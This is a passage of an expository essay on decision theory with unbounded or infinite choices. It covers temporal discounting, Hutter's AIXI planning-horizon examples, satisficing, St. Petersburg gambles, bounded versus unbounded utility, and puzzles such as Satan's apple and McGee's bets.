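| t | At most about 36.6 | 99 or 100 |
| 1.02ᵗ | No upper limit | None |

Discounting restores a best day if the discounted payoff approaches zero as the delay grows. If some day offers a positive payoff, all days after a certain date are worth less than that day. That leaves finitely many days to compare, so one of them must be best. The payoff of 1.02ᵗ grows too quickly for this to work. A lower discount factor, below 1/1.02 (about 0.980), would work, but the discounted payoff would then fall from the start and the agent would press at once. At exactly 1/1.02, all days would be equally good.

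If an agent can earn rewards on many days, we also need to limit the total value of the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 each day, everything after day 1,000 is worth at most 0.0043. Two policies that agree for the first 1,000 days differ in value by at most that much, so the utility function has no sudden drop at infinity. If the agent also has only finitely many possible actions and observations each day, its set of policies is compact and a best policy exists. Every policy is equalizing, so the agent can safely plan one step at a time with the Bellman equation.

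Not all forms of discounting have this effect. Psychologists often describe people's behavior with hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. If a delay of d days reduces a reward's weight to 1/(1 + d), then from day 0 a payoff of t units on day t is worth t/(1 + t). These values keep rising (1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on), so no day is best. The agent avoids waiting forever only because its preferences change, and by day 2 it would rather take 2 units immediately than wait a day for 3 units at half the weight.

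We might try to solve an undiscounted problem by using discount factors closer and closer to 1. Blackwell did this in 1962 for systems with finitely many states and actions, according to an abstract reprinted by Celebratio Mathematica. The method fails for the button paying 1 − (1/2)ᵗ. The best day to press is 6 with a discount factor of 0.99, 9 with 0.999 and 13 with 0.9999. As the factor approaches 1, the best discounted value also approaches 1, but the best policy approaches never pressing.

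### Death and deadlines

A constant risk of death has the same effect on expected utility as exponential discounting. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of dying each day and receives a payoff of t for pressing the button on day t, its expected payoff is 0.99ᵗ × t. It should again press on day 99 or 100, although its chance of surviving until day 100 is only about 37 per cent. Yu describes the general conversion, which replaces a discount factor of δ with a probability of 1 − δ that the process ends at each step.

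Mortality doesn't eliminate every procrastination problem. If the payoff on day t is 1.02ᵗ and the daily risk of death is below about 1.96 per cent, waiting another day still raises the expected payoff, even though an agent that always waits is certain to die with nothing.

A known deadline guarantees that a best policy exists if the agent has finitely many opportunities to act before it. An agent that can press the button only on days 1 to 365 should press on day 365. But as the deadline is set later and later, the best day also gets later, and the best policies again approach never pressing.

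Marcus Hutter considers these options in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* when choosing a planning horizon for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward in an unknown computable environment. If the agent's lifetime is known, it should maximise reward up to the end of that lifetime. But the lifetime is usually unknown, because people often decide how long to run an agent based on how good its outputs are. A constant survival probability γ gives exponential discounting, but it also introduces an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 days if γ is 0.99 per day.

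Hutter gives an example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy" in which an agent that works for √l consecutive days can then take l days of holiday. Work earns nothing, and each day of holiday earns one unit of reward. An agent that will live for 110 days should work for 10 and then rest for 100, and one that will live for 10,100 days should work for 100 and then rest for 10,000. Alternating between two days of work and four of holiday would earn only about two thirds of a unit per day. An agent with an infinite lifetime can always postpone the holiday to earn a longer one, so it works forever and its total reward is 0.

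Maximising the average reward per day would not solve the general problem. An average over an infinite future doesn't change if we alter the rewards on any finite number of days, so an agent could waste its first million days without lowering its score. Hutter also considers discounting that lets the horizon grow with the agent's age, and observes that people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. He leaves open whether the choice of horizon is a minor detail or a central problem for planning in AI.

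### Continuity and impatience

Discounting is more than a convenient way to get a best policy. The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that some simple conditions on preferences imply impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption programmes. The conditions are:

- **Continuity:** small changes to a programme do not cause sudden jumps in its utility.
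- **Sensitivity:** what happens in the first period can make a difference.
- **Stationarity:** putting the same first period in front of two programmes does not change their order.
- **No complementarity across time:** how the agent compares alternatives in one period does not depend on what it gets in others.
- **Best and worst programmes:** both exist.

A simple case shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a programme's utility is the utility of the first day plus a fixed weight a times the utility of the rest, evaluated as if it started today. Let R be the difference in utility between the best and worst programmes, and let r be the difference between the best and worst first days. Then

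R = r + aR, so a = 1 − r/R.

Sensitivity implies that r is above zero, and R is finite because the best and worst programmes have definite utilities. The weight a must therefore be less than 1, so the agent discounts the future. If R is 100 times r, the discount factor is 0.99. Koopmans's result also covers more complex ways of combining today's utility with the future's. Epstein (1983) extended the approach to uncertain outcomes and obtained a stronger conclusion about impatience.

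*Impatience and Accumulation* treats programmes as close when they nearly agree over a long initial stretch. Under this definition, a programme that gives the agent one good day, on day t, and nothing otherwise converges to a programme with no good days as t grows. If utility is continuous, the value of the good day must therefore shrink towards zero. An agent that cares equally about a good day whenever it comes has a utility function with a jump at infinity.

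This does not show that patience is irrational. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* recounts that Ramsey called discounting the utility of later times "ethically indefensible". In 1955, Robert Strotz argued for exponential discounting on the grounds that it is the only kind under which people stick to their plans as time passes. His argument does not count against patience either, because an agent with a discount factor of 1 also sticks to its plans. Temporal neutrality is the view that a good day matters equally whenever it occurs in a life. It still allows an agent to give less weight to a later reward that it may not live to receive, since the reason is the uncertainty and not the delay.

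Koopmans's continuity condition also differs from the continuity axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Their axiom places no limit on how much the distant future can matter, so a patient agent can satisfy it.

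## What to choose when no option is best

An agent that presses the button on day 20 gets within a millionth of the supremum, but if it must always maximise, it cannot choose day 20, because day 21 is better. To answer the numbered argument against expected utility theory, we must either relax the requirement to maximise or accept that some problems have no permissible choice.

### The same problem without numbers

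Giving up utility functions would not solve this problem. The rule that an agent may choose an option only if it prefers no other available option requires only a ranking of the options. If God lets someone choose any finite lifespan, and they always prefer a longer life, the rule forbids every choice because a longer lifespan is always available. This is true even if they have no idea how much better each extra year would be.

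Gaps in an agent's preferences can make what the rule requires stranger. Suppose Kay can have either the two-month painting course or any finite number of days at the beach. She always prefers an extra day at the beach, but she cannot compare the course with any number of beach days. For every beach holiday there is a longer one she prefers, but there is no option she prefers to the course. The rule therefore forbids every beach holiday and requires her to take the course, although she does not prefer the course to any of them.

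The academic with circular preferences among three contracts also finds every option worse than some other. We can blame the preferences there, but not in the button case, because an agent facing the button can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which don't restrict which lotteries are available. In the button case, the rule that an agent must always choose a maximum fails.

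Limiting that rule to problems that have a maximum would answer the argument. But if expected utility theory placed no constraints on choices in the other problems, it would permit never pressing the button just as it would permit pressing it on day 20.

### Rankings, thresholds and "good enough"

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that when no option is best, there is no "univocal answer" to what one should do. They would rank the choices instead of asking which is rational outright. For example, asking God for two years of life is better than asking for one, which is better than asking for none. If the utility of a longer life has an upper limit, they add the vague guideline of picking a large number to come close to the limit. If utility grows in proportion to the length of the life, they think even this guideline is unavailable unless we stipulate a threshold.

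The agent has to ask for some particular number of years, and the ranking, though not arbitrary itself, doesn't determine which. Arntzenius and colleagues compare the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old puzzle who stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. A real donkey would go to one of them rather than starve. The comparison makes it easier to see how an agent can act without a reason that singles out one option. However, the donkey loses nothing by its choice, whereas a person who asks for a million years could have had two million.

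Meacham adopts a rule that applies even when no act is best. If some available acts maximise expected utility, the agent must perform one of them. If none does, the agent may perform any act within 1/10ⁿ of a unit of the supremum or, when there is no supremum, any act worth at least 10ⁿ units, for some large n. With n = 3, for example, if a button pays 1 − (1/2)ᵗ units when pressed on day t, the agent may press it on day 10 or any later day. Meacham chooses this rule for convenience, to keep talking about what an agent ought to do, and mentions the alternative of only ranking the acts.

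The choice of n is arbitrary, and it raises the original problem again, since a larger n always guarantees the agent more. The unit of utility is also arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but pressing on day t now falls short of the supremum by 1,000 × (1/2)ᵗ, so with n = 3 the rule would forbid pressing before day 20. Measuring the shortfall as a fraction of the gap between never pressing and the supremum would avoid this, because that fraction does not depend on the scale. When utility has no upper limit, however, there is no such gap.

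The verdicts of Meacham's rule also change abruptly when there is a best option. If the button works only for the first trillion days, the agent must press it on the last one, so pressing on day 10 is forbidden. If we remove the deadline, pressing on day 10 becomes permissible, although it yields the same as before and the agent gives up at least as much by not waiting.

An agent that is always content with a good enough option avoids this jump. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for a rule of thumb that explains how people actually decide, such as stopping a search at the first acceptable option. Such a rule can make sense even for a maximiser if searching takes time or effort. In the 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing*, the philosopher Michael Slote defended the stronger claim that an agent may rationally take a good enough option even when it knows a better one is available. On that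 view, day 10 may be permissible with or without a deadline.

The usual objection to Slote, that turning down a free improvement for no reason seems irrational, is much weaker when no option is best, because the agent then passes up a free improvement whatever it does. Many philosophers, including Pollock, have found it obvious that an agent in such a case can rationally settle for some arbitrarily high level of well-being. Slote's standard of "good enough" is as arbitrary as Meacham's n unless the agent's own aims determine it. A person who wants to pay off a $50,000 debt has a reason to ask for at least that much, but no reason to stop at any particular larger sum.

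Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, offer a standard that needs no threshold. They think that choosing a dominated strategy is not especially blameworthy when every strategy is dominated. They criticise choosing a strategy only when it is dominated by one that is not itself dominated. This standard rules out a careless choice when there is a best option, but it rules out nothing in the case of the button. Even never pressing is allowed, because any day that is better than never pressing is worse than the next day. To exclude never pressing, we would need at least one further rule, such as never choosing an option that is worse than all the others.

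### Accepting that no choice is rational

The philosopher Roy Sorensen instead holds that when no option is optimal, any choice the agent makes is irrational. His view keeps the rule that an agent must choose an optimal option and gives up the premise that every problem has a permissible choice.

Chris Leong reaches a similar conclusion in *The Number Choosing Game*, a 2016 LessWrong post about an agent that names a number and receives that much utility. Leong argues that an agent that names x + 1 is more rational than one that names x and otherwise behaves in the same way, so no agent is perfectly rational. When a reader attributed the problem to unbounded utility, Leong replied with a version in which the agent may name any number below 100. Naming 99, 99.9 or 99.9999999 is still suboptimal in that version.

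In practice, the effort of saying a longer number would eventually outweigh the gain. Leong therefore imagines a device that exactly compensates the agent for this effort. The follow-up post, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, also places the game outside ordinary time, so a longer answer doesn't take time away from anything else.

Leong also denies that there is an objective line between rational and irrational choices in this game. Naming 2 may seem stupid when a billion was available, but naming a billion is open to the same objection, since the person who does so could have had a billion times as much with no more effort.

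Several readers blamed Leong's definition of perfect rationality as the ability to maximise utility, which is the first premise of the numbered argument. One saw no reason to accept it, since we can still call one action more rational than another when none is most rational. Another compared the game to linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints. A problem may turn out to have a best value, no solution that satisfies the constraints, or no upper limit on its value, and nobody considers the last result a failure of the method.

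Another suggestion was to let the agent answer with an endless sequence of better and better choices. A sequence counts as optimal if, for every available choice, it contains one at least as good. In the number game, the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on is optimal. This sequence reasonably describes the agent's preferences, but the being who runs the game will reward only one number, so the agent still has to choose one from the sequence.

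Theologians face a similar puzzle about a creator who must choose which world to create when there is always a better one. *The Unreal Problem of No Best World* rejects one of the assumptions about rationality that make a rational choice seem impossible here, and concludes that the lack of a best world poses no problem of rational choice for ideally rational agents.

Whether every choice in Leong's game is irrational or every choice is perfectly rational, naming 2 and naming a billion get the same verdict, which doesn't help anyone who has to name a number. The ranking does help, because it places a billion above 2, and the utilities show how much better it is. Someone who accepts Sorensen's view would need the same ranking to give any advice. The numbered argument therefore succeeds against an unrestricted duty to maximise, but not against using expected utility to compare the options.

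### Stopping at random

The agent could also let chance choose for it. In the number game, suppose it tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and then names 2ᵏ, where k is the number of tosses. The chance of needing exactly k tosses is (1/2)ᵏ, so the expected utility is

(1/2) × 2 + (1/4) × 4 + (1/8) × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no finite limit. The agent is certain, with probability 1, to name a number eventually, and its expected utility is higher than if it had named any particular number.

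A similar scheme works for the coin game in which heads triples the winnings and tails loses everything. Stopping after n flips has an expected utility of 1.5ⁿ. If the agent picks the number of flips at random beforehand, choosing n with probability ½ × (2/3)ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3, …, each stopping point contributes ½ to the expected utility. The total is again infinite, even though the agent leaves with nothing three times out of four.

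Stopping at random can give the agent infinite expected utility, which no other option can exceed. But the agent would do better, whatever number the coin tosses produce, by doubling that number before naming it.

| First tails on toss | Chance | Number in the original scheme | Number in the doubled scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

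The doubled scheme pays twice as much however the coin lands, but both schemes have infinite expected utility, so expected utility ranks them equally.

We can instead compare the schemes by their chances of reaching each level. The original scheme has a 1/512 chance of yielding at least 1,024, and the doubled scheme has a 1/256 chance. The doubled scheme is at least as likely to reach any given level, and more likely to reach some, so it *stochastically dominates* the original. This comparison works even if the two schemes use different coins, so that the original might happen to yield more. But there is again no best option, because the agent can improve any random scheme by doubling its numbers.

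Infinite expected utility is also a poor guide to how well the agent is likely to do. The original random scheme names 2 half the time, and an agent that simply named a billion would do better in all but about one case in 537 million. Expected utility theory still ranks the random scheme higher, because its rare successes can be of any size.

An agent that picks a number at random may not be willing to use it, either. Suppose the coin first lands tails on the fourth toss, so the agent should name 16. Before answering, it can consider starting again, and a new series of tosses is worth more to it than any finite number. It would have the same reason to start again after drawing a trillion. An agent that reconsiders after every draw therefore keeps procrastinating and never answers.

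### A gamble with no fair price

The random scheme is a version of the St. Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738 and attributed to Nicolaus Bernoulli. The original game pays the same numbers in money, starting with $2 for tails on the first toss. Daniel observed that a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man, so one can easily doubt that the money prizes have infinite expected utility. The random scheme avoids this doubt because its prizes are amounts of utility.

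Russell and Isaacs describe Lin, who values every dollar equally, and ask what she should pay for a ticket. If the game stopped after n tosses and paid nothing when no tails had appeared, its expected value would be exactly $n. The full game is better than every such shortened game, so for Lin it is worth more than any finite sum. But suppose something else, such as true love, is also worth more to her than any finite sum. She would be certain to lose by exchanging it for the ticket, because the ticket always pays a finite amount. So no outcome is exactly as good as the ticket, and anything definite Lin could give for it would be too little or too much. For the same reason, adding infinite numbers to the utility scale would not give the ticket a value.

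The missing price causes practical trouble when Lin can learn how a game turned out. She holds a ticket, and someone in Long Beach offers to swap it for $100 plus a ticket to a separate game of the same kind. The trip costs $50, so she goes. On the doorstep, she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket, whose result she does not know, is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had paid.

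If Lin had predicted this choice, she would have stayed at home. But Russell and Isaacs construct another case, in which Lin does use backward induction. The other person will visit Lin, tell her what her own ticket has paid, and let her swap it for theirs for $100. She foresees that she will pay for the swap whatever she hears, so she pays $50 now to prevent the visit. Yet she could have kept her ticket for free by allowing the visit and refusing the swap.

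The agent with Allais preferences had a similar problem and could escape it by being resolute. Lin could likewise plan to refuse the swap and then carry out her plan. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because decision theory would then guide her choice of plan but none of her later choices.

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's trouble to the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. Savage's original sure-thing principle concerns questions with finitely many possible answers. If an agent would consider one option at least as good as another whichever answer it learned, it should consider that option at least as good before learning the answer. Russell and Isaacs extend this to questions with infinitely many answers, provided that each answer has a positive probability. If Lin learned what her own ticket paid, she would prefer the other one, whatever the amount. If she learned what the other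 ticket paid, she would prefer her own. The extended principle therefore requires her to prefer each ticket to the other, which she cannot do.

### Should utility have an upper limit?

Lin's trouble would disappear if utility had an upper and a lower limit, because every gamble would then have a finite expected utility. Savage accepted such limits. But they would not provide a best option where none exists. The button that yields 1 − (1/2)ᵗ has limited utility, yet there is no best day to press it. The case for limiting utility must therefore rest on gambles such as Lin's.

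Russell and Isaacs reject several of the usual arguments for a limit. They distrust intuitions about large numbers, including the common one that it is foolish to pay a lot for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. They cite an experiment in which people asked about saving 20,000 birds were willing to pay no more than people asked about saving 2,000. They rely instead on the claim that the best arguments for Savage's principle support the extended version equally well. An agent that violates either version can choose a dominated strategy, pay to avoid information, and refuse the advice of a friend who has the same values and knows more.

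Russell and Isaacs show that an agent with complete and transitive preferences satisfies the infinite version of independence exactly when it satisfies ordinary independence and there is no endless sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. One gamble is at least twice as good as another, relative to some baseline, if a coin toss between the first gamble and the baseline is at least as good as getting the second gamble for certain. Ruling out such sequences is slightly different from imposing an upper limit.

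This still allows some things to be infinitely better than others. Their example is Maggie, for whom any increase in the chance of visiting the aquarium outweighs any change in the chance of visiting the park. Her preferences violate the continuity axiom, so no ordinary utility function represents them. A pair of numbers can represent them if we compare the chances of the aquarium first and use the chances of the park only to break ties. The only possible outcomes are these two outings and staying at home, so endless doubling is impossible.

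The case for such a restriction can be no stronger than the case for independence. Someone who thinks an agent may be resolute, or may reasonably pay to avoid its own later choices, can excuse Lin in the same way they would excuse an agent with Allais preferences. Russell and Isaacs acknowledge this, and address their argument to people who already accept the sure-thing principle because of what happens to agents who violate it.

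Arntzenius and colleagues call banning unbounded utility a "craven line of retreat", to be used only as a last resort. They imagine Methuselah sincerely reporting that, for any chance p above zero, there is some number of years n such that he would rather have a chance p of living n extra years than $1 for certain. This preference seems perfectly coherent. But if the dollar adds d to his utility, then n extra years must add more than d/p. Since p can be as small as we like, his utility has no upper limit.

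They also deny that a loss like Lin's proves anyone irrational. Each choice may be correct when the agent makes it, and an agent that cannot control its future choices may lose money even if its reasoning is sound. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defense does not depend on infinity. If it works, it also excuses agents who violate the finite sure-thing principle, and so undermines a major argument for expected utility theory.

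A limit on utility has strange consequences of its own. The philosopher Vann McGee pointed out that it would require us, for some distant date, to give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, develops a similar argument about saving lives. Suppose there is a limit to how much utility happy lives can contribute, and that n happy lives come within a tiny amount ε of it. Consider two gambles, each decided by a fair coin:

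| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One happy person exists and gets a chocolate bar | Of 100n babies, n survive and have happy lives |
| No chocolate | One happy person exists and gets no chocolate bar | All 100n babies survive and have happy lives |

If the chocolate bar adds one unit of utility, it raises the first gamble's expected utility by ½. The second gamble saves 99n more lives on tails, but this raises its expected utility by at most ε/2, so under expected utility theory, the first gamble is better. Goodsell considers this ridiculous. Such cases also trouble Russell and Isaacs, who find Methuselah's preferences reasonable and the Snickers preference weird, and are not sure what to conclude.

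Unbounded utility also has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose humanity can either flourish for certain or take a gamble in which an asteroid will almost certainly destroy it. Goodsell explains that if utility has no upper limit, some prize would be great enough to make the gamble worth taking, however small the chance of surviving it. Many people would reject this conclusion as firmly as Goodsell rejects the chocolate.

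Jeffrey tried to allow outcomes of any finite utility while excluding the St. Petersburg game. Anyone who offers the game, Jeffrey argued, "is a liar", because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell answers that the agent need not be sure of receiving the prize, as long as the probability of receiving it does not fall too quickly as the prize grows. The number game provides a more direct answer. If a being could award whatever number the agent names, the agent could create its own St. Petersburg game with just a coin. So anyone who uses the number game to criticise expected utility theory cannot also dismiss St. Petersburg gambles as impossible.

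We might worry that a theory with unbounded utility would contradict itself. Goodsell illustrates this worry with two gambles on the same series of coin tosses. The first pays 2ᵏ if the first tails comes on toss k. The second ignores the first toss and starts counting at the second. Both gambles give the same chances of the same prizes, so they seem equally good.

Suppose we learn that, after the opening toss, it took n more tosses to get tails. The second gamble then pays 2ⁿ for certain. The first pays 2 if the opening toss was tails and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it was heads, which averages 2ⁿ + 1. The first gamble is therefore better whatever n is, and the Countable Sure Thing Principle implies that it is better even before we learn n.

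Goodsell resolves the contradiction by giving up that principle. The remaining theory, published as *Decision theory unbound* (2024), keeps completeness, transitivity, the finite sure-thing principle and unbounded utility, and requires an agent to prefer a gamble to any other that it stochastically dominates. Goodsell proves that these axioms are consistent, so no further paradox can follow from them. The theory ranks the doubled number scheme above the original, which expected utility alone could not do. *Utility need not be bounded*, an online post, revises Savage's axioms to similar effect, but admits games such as St. Petersburg only as "second-class citizens".

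These theories don't help Lin, since an agent can satisfy Goodsell's axioms and still make her wasted trip. Goodsell also points out that giving up the Countable Sure Thing Principle removes the most natural argument for ranking gambles with infinitely many outcomes by their expected utility, even when the expected utilities are finite. The remaining axioms require an agent to rank gambles with finitely many outcomes this way, but they neither imply nor exclude the same ranking for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Anyone who wants to extend the rule to those gambles needs another reason for it.

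## Sensible choices that add up to disaster

Lin wastes $50 through choices that each look sensible when she makes them. The man in Purgatory who keeps accepting a day in Hell in return for two later days in Heaven loses far more, because he makes infinitely many such choices. If perfectly rational agents can also suffer losses like these, a predictable loss does not prove an agent irrational. That would threaten the money-pump arguments for expected utility theory.

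### Ignoring one's own future choices

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne call the Purgatory puzzle "Trumped" because the man in it is Donald Trump. They fault him for judging each deal as if it were the only one. Two days in Heaven are worth a day in Hell only if he eventually gets them, and he won't if he accepts every later deal. If refusing a deal ends the offers, and he correctly predicts that he would accept all the later ones, he should refuse today's and go to Heaven for the days he has already earned.

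He makes the same mistake in a puzzle about money. At 12:00, a bank offers him ten numbered roubles if he then burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. It repeats the offer with the next ten roubles at 12:30, 12:45 and so on, infinitely many times before 1:00. Each offer leaves him nine roubles richer, so he has 90 after ten offers and 900 after a hundred. But he burns rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second and rouble n at the nth, so by 1:00 he has burned them all. Accepting only the first offer would gain him nine roubles, but accepting it gains him nothing if he also accepts all the others.

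An agent that predicts its own choices avoids this mistake. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore devised a harder puzzle, in which each choice looks right whatever the agent expects to do later.

### Satan's apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, and the utility of each piece equals its size. Eve eats whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden, which has a utility of −10. There is no penalty for taking finitely many.

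| Pieces Eve takes | Utility |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first three | 0.875 |
| The first ten | about 0.999 |
| All except the first | 0.5 − 10 = −9.5 |
| All | 1 − 10 = −9 |

Satan argues that Eve should take the first piece whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, the first piece adds half a unit and brings no penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway, so she may as well have more apple. Decision theorists say taking the piece *dominates* refusing it. The same argument applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had taken none.

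Eve's utilities all lie between −10 and 1, so an upper limit on utility would not help her.

### Choosing all the pieces at once

Suppose first that Eve makes a single decision about exactly which pieces to take. Satan's argument then fails, although similar arguments work when there are finitely many options. Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of choosing an outfit for a party. Your green trousers look better than your other trousers with every combination of shoes, socks and shirt. Since you own finitely many clothes, some outfit must be best. It must include the green trousers, because swapping them into an outfit without them would improve it.

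The argument works only if there is a best outfit, and Eve has no best set of pieces. She can improve any finite set by adding a piece, and every infinite set is worse than taking nothing. The values of the finite sets approach 1 without reaching it. Taking piece 1 dominates refusing it, but this shows only that any set without piece 1 can be improved, and so can any set that contains it. Eve should choose some finite set, though she faces the usual difficulty of deciding which one when none is best.

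Taking every piece is also the only choice that Eve cannot improve by changing her mind about a single piece. If she has refused any piece, she does better by adding it. If she has taken them all and gives back one piece, or a million, she still has infinitely many but has less to eat. She can stay in Eden only by giving up infinitely many pieces together, and if she considers one piece at a time, she never compares that option with taking them all.

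### Choosing one piece at a time

Now suppose Satan offers the pieces one after another, faster and faster, so that Eve makes infinitely many decisions within two minutes. What she should do depends on whether she can bind herself, that is, irrevocably commit to a future course of action. If she can, she might commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. Choosing among commitments is then the same as choosing among sets of pieces.

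If Eve cannot bind herself, her decision should depend on how she thinks each choice will affect the later ones. Suppose she is sure that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all. She is then choosing between −9 and 0, and should refuse. This influence has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with pointing out that if, after refusing, Eve still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

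The remaining possibility is that Eve is sure her present choice has no influence on later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is then rationally required to take every piece, and so to lose Eden. A plan to stop after a million pieces would not help, because she could still take the next piece, and taking it would still be better than refusing it.

They make this conclusion easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Advisor 37 knows that her choice won't affect the others, so taking piece 37 can only add a little apple to whatever Eve gets from them. She should therefore take it. Every other advisor should reason the same way, and together their choices make Eve lose her home.

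Advisor 37 might think that the others are like her and will probably refuse if she does. Under evidential decision theory, this is a reason to refuse, because the value of a choice depends partly on what it indicates. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reason because they accept causal decision theory, under which only a choice's effects matter.

They hold that Eve is rational but unlucky. They consider the objection that each of her choices is rational but the whole pattern is not, and reply that an agent makes particular decisions at particular times and never chooses the pattern as a whole. If each decision is rational, decision theory gives no grounds for criticising her.

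They apply the same principle to Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent between the two, and he happens to say "0" every time. If Fred could have made winning more likely by forming an intention at the start to say "1", he was irrational not to form it. If he couldn't, none of his choices was irrational. This is less convincing than the case of the advisors, since Fred loses a prize that he could have won, without giving anything up, by following any of many simple patterns.

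### Does the inability to commit excuse the theory?

Meacham calls the idea behind this defence the *Binding Principle*. The principle is that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory of decision making if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Expected utility theory leads Eve to disaster only when she cannot commit herself in advance, so on this principle her case shows that commitment is useful, not that the theory is wrong.

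Meacham distinguishes two possible meanings of "binding". It could be a kind of willpower, the ability to make a plan and always carry it out, or an additional option that takes the agent straight to the result of a plan. The defence requires the second meaning. An agent with perfect willpower who always follows expected utility theory would still take each piece, because refusing one would violate the theory.

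This makes the defence look weaker, because an Eve who can bind herself has options that the original Eve lacks. Saying that the theory would serve her well with those options is like saying that she would be fine in some other situation. Meacham compares this to a defence that some causal decision theorists offer in a case called Death in Damascus. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and will die if he chooses the city where Death is waiting. Death chose that city using an excellent prediction of where the man would go. Whichever city he leans towards, he has reason to expect Death there and to prefer the other. If he can choose by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict, the instability disappears and he has an even chance of survival, but he then faces a different and much easier problem.

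The Binding Principle would also excuse bad results that don't involve infinity. In a variant by Reed Richter, the man stands halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall. He decides on each step separately. Whenever he makes progress towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns back, so he spends four hours wandering in the desert before he has to hurry to the nearer one. He can foresee this delay and would avoid it if he could bind himself to one direction, so under the Binding Principle it would not count against causal decision theory.

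Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. This excuse doesn't cover Eve's disaster, because other theories can avoid it. Meacham's example is *cohesive decision theory*, under which an agent evaluates complete strategies by its initial beliefs and utilities and then does whatever a best strategy prescribes for its present situation. Eve has no best strategy, so the theory needs a threshold for which strategies are good enough. If coming within a millionth of the supremum is enough, she may stop after piece 20. She doesn't need willpower or an earlier plan, because at piece 21 she still evaluates strategies by her initial beliefs and utilities.

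However, taking piece 21 also belongs to a good enough strategy, and so does taking piece 22. Cohesive decision theory therefore no longer requires Eve to take every piece, but it never requires her to stop. Resolute choice does forbid her to continue if she planned to stop at a certain piece. Cohesive decision theory can also give bad advice. An alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar would do best to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, even if she expects to give in once she arrives.

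Meacham is right that binding doesn't remove the counterintuitive result, and concludes only that this result should count against the standard theory when we compare it with other theories. Those theories also have a drawback in Eve's case, because she can stop only by refusing a piece that she wants and that would do her no harm by itself.

### McGee's bets

Vann McGee constructed a similar puzzle with chances. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and offers a gambler who values every dollar equally an endless list of bets. Here are the first three in the version by Arntzenius and colleagues:

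| Bet | First tails on toss 1 (chance 1/2) | First tails on toss 2 (chance 1/4) | First tails on toss 3 (chance 1/8) | Never tails (chance 0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$3 | – | – | −$1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | −$4 | +$9 | – | – | $0.25 |
| 3 | – | −$10 | +$21 | – | $0.125 |

For each later bet, the loss is twice the previous loss plus $2, and the gain is twice the previous gain plus $3. From the second bet on, bet n has an expected value of (1/2)ⁿ dollars, so every bet is favourable. But if the gambler accepts them all, he is certain to lose a dollar. If the first tails comes on toss 1, he wins $3 on the first bet and loses $4 on the second. If it comes on toss 2, he wins $9 on the second bet and loses $10 on the third, and so on.

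Taking only the first N bets has an expected value of 2 − (1/2)ᴺ dollars, which rises towards $2 as N grows. This average comes from a large prize that the gambler rarely wins. With ten bets, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069 and loses a dollar in almost all other cases. Each further bet cancels the previous prize and replaces it with a bigger, less likely one. Taking all the bets cancels every prize and leaves him with only the loss.

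McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must have an upper bound. In *Trust in Bayes*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky answered that the value of taking all the bets is not the limit of the values of taking finitely many, so there is no reason the rational decision should be the limit of the finite decisions. A critic replied in the comments that with bounded utilities, the expected value of a package always equals the sum of the expected values of its bets, so judging bets separately is safe. Yudkowsky thought this did not solve the main problem, because an agent with bounded utility can still keep trading a reward for a slightly better one tomorrow.

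When the gambler must decide on all the bets at once, Arntzenius and colleagues treat him like Eve. Each bet improves any finite selection of the others, but this does not mean that he should take them all. He should choose among whole selections. Some of these are hard to evaluate. If he takes only the odd-numbered bets, for example, his expected value is

½ × 3 − ¼ × 10 + ⅛ × 21 − 1/16 × 46 + …,

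which never settles on a number. They are content to say that such a selection cannot in general be compared with others.

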